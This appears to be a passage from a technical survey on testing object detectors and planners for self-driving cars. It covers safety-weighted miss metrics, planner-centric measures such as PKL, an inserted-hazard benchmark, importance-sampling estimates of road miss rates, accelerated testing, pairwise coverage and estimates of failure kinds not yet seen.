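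The stricter filter would be a poor choice for the pedestrian behind the van. While she stands at the kerb, it would predict that she will stay there, so it would drop her from the results. The loose filter would keep her, but also almost everyone else on the pavement. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment* proposes a measure designed to account for uncertainty about how pedestrians and cyclists will move, which suits this case better.

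Kaul and colleagues tested three detectors on cars and trucks in two datasets. In nuScenes, between 70 and 84 per cent of the missed objects were in the safe range. For both vehicle types in both datasets, ranking the detectors by critical misses gave the same order as ranking them by all misses. In these tests, the measure was therefore more useful for choosing which misses to investigate than for choosing a detector. Kaul and colleagues recommend it for finding failures, not for certifying safety.

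Other measures also account for how much damage a collision would do. *EPSM* (2025) weights objects by how necessary it is to detect them and how severe a collision with them would be. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) combines speed, orientation, distance, size and potential damage in a single score. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) uses a simpler geometric rule, which Kaul and colleagues describe as requiring the predicted box to cover the whole object as seen from the car and from above. This could matter for a half-hidden pedestrian, because a detector might draw a box around only the visible half. The paper reports checking its measure against collision rates in simulated driving.

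### The effect on a planned path

Braking isn't the only possible response to an object, so researchers have also measured how a detector's errors change the path that a planner would choose. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, introduced the best-known measure of this kind, the planning KL-divergence (PKL). It works as follows:

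1. They trained a neural network on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths from nuScenes. Given a map and the boxes from the last two seconds, the network predicts how likely the car is to be in each 30-centimetre square at each moment of the next four seconds.
2. They run the network with the ground-truth boxes, which gives the probabilities P.
3. They run it again with the detector's boxes, which gives the probabilities Q.
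4. For each moment, they calculate the Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from P, and add up the results.

The divergence at one moment is

D = Σ P(x) ln[P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum covers all positions x. It is zero if the detector's errors don't change the plan at all.

In the scene with ten pedestrians, suppose the car can only slow down or continue. With all the correct boxes, the planner gives slowing down a probability of 90 per cent. If the detector misses the woman in the lane, this falls to 20 per cent, and D is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8), or 1.15. If the detector misses the man on the pavement, the probability falls only to 89 per cent, and D is 0.0005. The first miss therefore counts more than 2,000 times as much as the second. These probabilities are invented, but Philion and colleagues found the same tendency in real scenes, where removing the boxes of closer or faster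 vehicles raised PKL but hardly changed the official nuScenes score.

They also chose 75 scenes in which PKL and the nuScenes score disagreed about which of two sets of errors was more dangerous, and asked people recruited online to decide. Of the 730 responses, 79 per cent agreed with PKL. This supports the idea that PKL matches human intuition, but it isn't evidence about crashes. Some comments suggested that not everyone had understood the task.

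PKL is only as good as its planner, a network that learned from ordinary recorded driving. If few of the recorded drivers slowed down for a pedestrian half hidden behind a van, the planner won't either, and a detector that misses her will score almost as well as one that finds her. The planner also receives boxes without class labels, so a detector could label every pedestrian a traffic cone without affecting its PKL. Philion and colleagues recommend PKL as an alternative to other measures, not as the only one.

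*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) found that PKL agreed with mean average precision (mAP) overall but differed from it in dense traffic, at intersections, at high speed, in rain and at night. It also noted that the planner isn't given the car's route, so it may be unable to determine which way to turn at an intersection. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) proposes a successor that examines the planning process more directly, and reports serious errors that PKL missed. In one example, a perception error turned gentle braking into a violent jolt.

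According to *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024), the usual practice is to compute both the mean and the median of PKL over a dataset. A few dangerous misses among thousands of harmless frames can raise the mean but will barely change the median, so the median is of little use for rare cases.

There is also evidence against relying on planners. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) compared several measures of detector performance with how well a complete system drove using each detector. A planner-based measure had a correlation of 0.78 with the driving score and 0.77 with the number of collisions, but measures based on mAP did considerably better. The study used only one planner and a fairly simple driving score. Its results suggest that ordinary scores can be adequate for ranking detectors on typical traffic. But a stress test needs to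 show which misses are dangerous, and a ranking of whole detectors doesn't show that.

### How inserted hazards change planned paths

Luo and colleagues measured planned paths differently for *ExceptionDrive*. They edited hazards, such as a collapsed road surface or a pedestrian emerging from a hidden position, into real nuScenes images. A vision-language model chose suitable scenes for 21 kinds of hazard and reviewed the edits, leaving 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes. The researchers inspected 168 pairs and approved 163.

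After such an edit, the recorded driver's path may run through the hazard, so it can no longer serve as the correct answer. Luo and colleagues instead marked a region on the ground that the car must not enter. Stopping, giving way and driving around the hazard can all be acceptable. If the planned path enters the region, its clearance score is 0. Otherwise, the score is the path's distance from the region divided by the required distance, up to a maximum of 1. They also measured how far the edit moved the planned path. The table gives the results for four of the seven planners.

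| Planner | Paths that enter the region | Average clearance score | Average change in path |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.1% | 21.0% | 1.57 m |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.9% | 19.6% | 2.20 m |
| AutoVLA | 81.9% | 10.4% | 1.97 m |
| DrivoR | 92.1% | 4.9% | 1.25 m |

ST-P3 avoided the region in 21.9 per cent of scenes and scored 21.0, so when it avoided the region, it nearly always kept the full distance. AutoVLA avoided the region in 18.1 per cent of scenes but kept, on average, little more than half the required distance. Impromptu VLA changed its path the most but still entered the region slightly more often than ST-P3. A large change shows that the hazard affected the plan, but the new plan may still be unsafe. PKL has a similar weakness because it measures how much a plan changes without measuring whether the change is dangerous.

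A system may detect a hazard and still plan an unsafe path, so an unsafe path doesn't prove that the system missed the hazard. Luo and colleagues evaluated predicted paths, which a moving car could correct a moment later. A useful baseline would be how often the original path, planned without the hazard, crosses the same region.

The rates of 78 to 92 per cent cannot be used as failure rates for ordinary driving, because every edited scene in this benchmark contains a hazard and the mix of hazards depends on which ones suited the recorded streets. Hazards that emerge suddenly make up 26 per cent of the scenes, while conflicts over signals and rules make up only 4 per cent.

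### From the test to the road

To correct for the difference between the test distribution and the road distribution, engineers can apply the reweighting used earlier for parallel and angled vans to each test scene. Let p(x) be how often scenes of kind x occur on the road, q(x) how often they occur in the test, and m(x) the detector's miss rate on them. The miss rate on the road is

R = Σ p(x) m(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × m(x).

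The second form has the same value but is an average over the test distribution. Engineers can therefore estimate R by giving each test scene the weight p/q, adding up the weights of the scenes with a miss, and dividing by the total number of test scenes. This method is called importance sampling. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes its use for self-driving cars, where testers sample dangerous events more often than they occur on the road and the weights correct for this.

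In the running example, 1 in 10,000 pedestrian encounters on the road involves a pedestrian half hidden behind a van. Suppose half of the test scenes show this case, and the detector misses 20 per cent of the half-hidden pedestrians and 1 per cent of the others. The table gives the calculation for 10,000 test scenes.

| | Rare case | Ordinary encounters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road frequency, p | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 1 |
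| Test frequency, q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weight, p/q | 0.0002 | 1.9998 | |
| Misses | 1,000 | 50 | 1,050 |
| Weighted misses | 0.2 | 99.99 | 100.19 |

The raw miss rate in the test is 10.5 per cent, but the estimated rate on the road is about 1.002 per cent. The rare case accounts for 95 per cent of the misses in the test and only 0.2 per cent of those on the road.

It doesn't follow that the rare case is unimportant, because the misses may differ greatly in harm. Many ordinary misses last a single frame, and Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, note that the tracker will very likely repair a miss of that kind. A miss behind the van may last until the pedestrian is too close for the car to stop. If an average miss in the rare case is 1,000 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the expected harm per encounter, in units of one ordinary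 miss, is

0.0001 × 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.9999 × 0.01 = 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03.

The rare case now accounts for two thirds of the harm. Halving its miss rate would lower the overall miss rate by only 0.001 percentage points but would remove a third of the harm. The two-thirds share depends heavily on the factor of 1,000. It would be 17 per cent with a factor of 100 and 95 per cent with a factor of 10,000. Engineers need to justify this factor as carefully as the miss rates, for instance using impact speeds and injury data.

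Impossible layouts have p = 0, so they don't affect the estimate, but they use up test runs that could have improved it. Leaving out possible scenes is more serious because it biases the estimate. Suppose 1 in 1,000 pedestrians on the road is carrying something large, such as a mattress, and the detector misses half of them. If the test contains no such pedestrians and the engineers treat them as ordinary encounters, their estimate stays at 1.002 per cent, while the true rate is 1.05 per cent. This error is about 25 times as large as the amount the pedestrian behind the van adds to the failure rate. A test that uses only realistic layouts can therefore also give a biased estimate, if engineers count only common scenes as realistic.

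### Errors in the road frequencies

Any error in p changes the weights in proportion. If the pedestrian behind the van occurs in 1 of 5,000 encounters, this case causes twice as many misses and twice as much harm as the engineers calculated. The overall miss rate rises only from 1.002 to 1.004 per cent, but the expected harm rises by two thirds, from 0.03 to 0.05.

More test scenes don't reduce this error. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes modelling uncertainty, which a better model of the road can reduce, from sampling uncertainty, which more simulation runs can reduce. With 5,000 test scenes of the rare case, the sampling uncertainty in the 20 per cent miss rate is about 1.1 percentage points either way. But the frequency of a layout that a fleet recorded three times in a year is uncertain by a factor of about 14. Engineers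 eventually gain more by searching driving logs for further examples than by rendering more scenes.

Errors in p often come from combining conditions. Suppose 2 per cent of street lamps are out and 30 per cent of pedestrians wear dark coats. Multiplying these gives 0.6 per cent, which assumes the two are independent. If repairs are slower in winter, when more people wear dark coats, the combination occurs more than 0.6 per cent of the time, and the test will underestimate the risk.

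The mix of scenes also affects precision, and a test with many rare scenes is better suited to estimating harm than to estimating the overall miss rate. In the example, the 5,000 ordinary scenes leave the overall miss rate uncertain by about 0.28 percentage points. Drawing 10,000 scenes in the road's proportions would reduce that uncertainty to 0.20 points, but only about one scene would show the rare case, far too few to estimate its share of the harm.

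### Accelerated testing

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) at the University of Michigan used this weighting on a much larger scale in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*. They simulated motorway traffic in which most vehicles behave as recorded drivers do. At selected moments, one vehicle makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in front of the test car, far more often than real drivers would. If a real driver would cut in at that moment with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the simulation raises this to 1 in 10, a crash that follows gets a weight of 0.001.

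They changed only a few moves because importance sampling becomes very inefficient when it alters many variables at once. The weights for successive changes multiply, so after two such moves the weight is one in a million. In a test with many altered moves, most crashes would have almost no effect on the estimate and a few would dominate it.

The natural probabilities came from large driving studies in Michigan. The researchers used only recordings made on dry motorways in daylight, at speeds of 20 to 40 metres per second. The probabilities are therefore well founded for those conditions but would be no use for a city street at night.

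*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used reinforcement learning to choose the dangerous moves. The software learned only from moments when a crash was near, which made up 0.7 per cent of the time steps in one experiment. On a simulated two-lane motorway, the test car crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 runs of 400 metres with these moves, compared with 1.58 of every 10 million in natural simulated traffic. After weighting, the crash rates from the two simulations agreed within the precision of the test.

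Reaching the same precision took 190 million runs in natural traffic and an average of 91,000 in the altered traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the altered traffic, but the number of runs fell by less than that because the crashes' weights vary, which makes each one less informative. The altered test therefore needs about 290 crashes, roughly ten times as many as the 30 or so needed in natural traffic.

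These experiments test driving decisions rather than object detection, because the simulation varied what other vehicles did but not how visible they were. Even when the researchers put a real car on a test track, the surrounding traffic was virtual, so the result doesn't show whether a detector would have found those vehicles on a road. The agreement between the two simulations shows that the weighting works, but not that the natural simulation matches real traffic.

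The same method could work for detectors. Engineers would sample hidden pedestrians, failed lamps and dark coats more often than they occur in real driving, and record a weight for each scene. The main obstacle is that they would need to know how often each condition and each combination naturally occurs. Driving logs are less likely to contain this information than the speeds and positions of vehicles.

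### Covering combinations of conditions

Engineers also need a rule for when they have tested enough. The simplest rules count how many conditions the tests have covered. Yildiz and colleagues, for instance, check recorded driving against a list of 95 types of traffic conflict from a large American study of human drivers. The list classifies conflicts mainly by how road users' paths meet, so a recording could include every type without containing a half-hidden pedestrian at night.

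For detectors, engineers can instead list conditions such as concealment and lighting and count their combinations. The van example has five degrees of concealment, four distances, three levels of street lighting and three kinds of clothing, or 180 combinations. Many failures need only two conditions to occur together, such as a dark coat and a failed lamp. Pairwise coverage requires every value of each condition to appear at least once with every value of every other condition. The number of pairs here is

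5×4 + 5×3 + 5×3 + 4×3 + 4×3 + 3×3 = 83.

Each scene has one value for each of the four conditions, so it contains six pairs. Twenty well-chosen scenes are enough to include all 83 pairs. Fewer would not be enough, because concealment and distance alone have 20 pairs and each scene can include only one of them. The reduction in scenes grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with four values each have more than a million combinations, but a few dozen scenes can include every pair.

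However, a failure may occur only when three conditions are combined. The van example has 201 possible triples, and 20 scenes can contain at most 80 of them. A test could therefore cover every pair of conditions and still miss a failure that occurs only when the pedestrian is half hidden, wears a dark coat and stands under a failed lamp. Engineers can require tests to cover triples of the conditions they consider most dangerous.

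One success per combination is also weak evidence. Li and colleagues, who analysed tests for whole driving systems, argue that coverage rules rely on behaviour many systems don't show. For example, a system that passes a critical test should also pass less critical ones, and one that completes a manoeuvre should also complete it from any point along the way. Most of the eight open driving systems they tested didn't meet these conditions. A detector can be just as inconsistent, finding a pedestrian in one image but missing her in another where only the van's colour is different. Engineers therefore need many varied scenes for each combination. Even if a detector has no misses in 30 scenes, its true miss rate could still be up to about 10 per cent, by the 3/n rule.

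A coverage percentage also depends on which conditions the testers list. Zhang and colleagues consider the number of possible scenarios virtually infinite and know of no method that completely defines an operational design domain. If nobody lists "carrying a mattress" as a condition, a test can reach 100 per cent coverage without including it.

### New kinds of failure and those not yet seen

Another rule is to stop testing when new scenes no longer reveal new kinds of failure. Suppose engineers run 10,000 randomly drawn scenes, group the misses by cause and find 25 kinds of failure. Six kinds occurred once and three occurred twice. Engineers following this rule might stop if the last 2,000 scenes produced no new kind.

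The kinds that occurred only once provide a better guide. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good showed that their number, divided by the number of scenes, estimates the probability that the next scene will reveal something new. Here it is 6 / 10,000, or about one new kind of failure in every 1,700 scenes. Ecologists use a related formula by Anne Chao to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If f₁ kinds occurred once and f₂ occurred twice, the number still unseen is at least about

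f₁² / 2f₂ = 6² / (2 × 3) = 6.

So the engineers have probably found at most 25 of about 31 kinds. The estimate is rough, and it doesn't show what the other six are or how dangerous they might be.

Both estimates assume that the scenes are independent random draws from one distribution. An automatic search breaks this assumption because it returns to scenes similar to those where the detector has already failed. The estimates also apply only to the test distribution. A new kind of failure might appear once in 1,700 test scenes but much more or less often on the road. If engineers treat every coat colour as a separate kind of failure, the estimates will rise because more kinds will occur only once. Engineers should therefore fix the grouping rules before they count.

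Stopping as soon as a result looks good can also mislead. Suppose a detector must pass 30,000 scenes without a miss to show that its miss rate is below 1 in 10,000. A detector whose true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If engineers keep testing it on fresh sets of 30,000 scenes, it has a 51 per cent chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. They should set the number of scenes and attempts in advance, and restart the count when they change the detector.

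The practitioners Song and colleagues interviewed had no established method for deciding when coverage is sufficient. The rules above can make that decision more explicit. For example, a team could require that the upper limit of its harm estimate stay below a target even with the least favourable plausible value of p, that every listed pair have at least 300 varied scenes, and that fewer than 1 in 10,000 new scenes reveal a new kind of failure.

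None of these rules can guarantee that no serious failure remains. They can't account for conditions that the test never generates, or for a simulator in which the detector finds pedestrians it would miss on a real street. Li and colleagues conclude that it is currently impossible to obtain strong enough guarantees for the essential properties of driving systems. Traffic also changes after testing ends, for instance when a city allows electric scooters on its roads. This can change p, and therefore the estimated risk, even if the detector stays the same.
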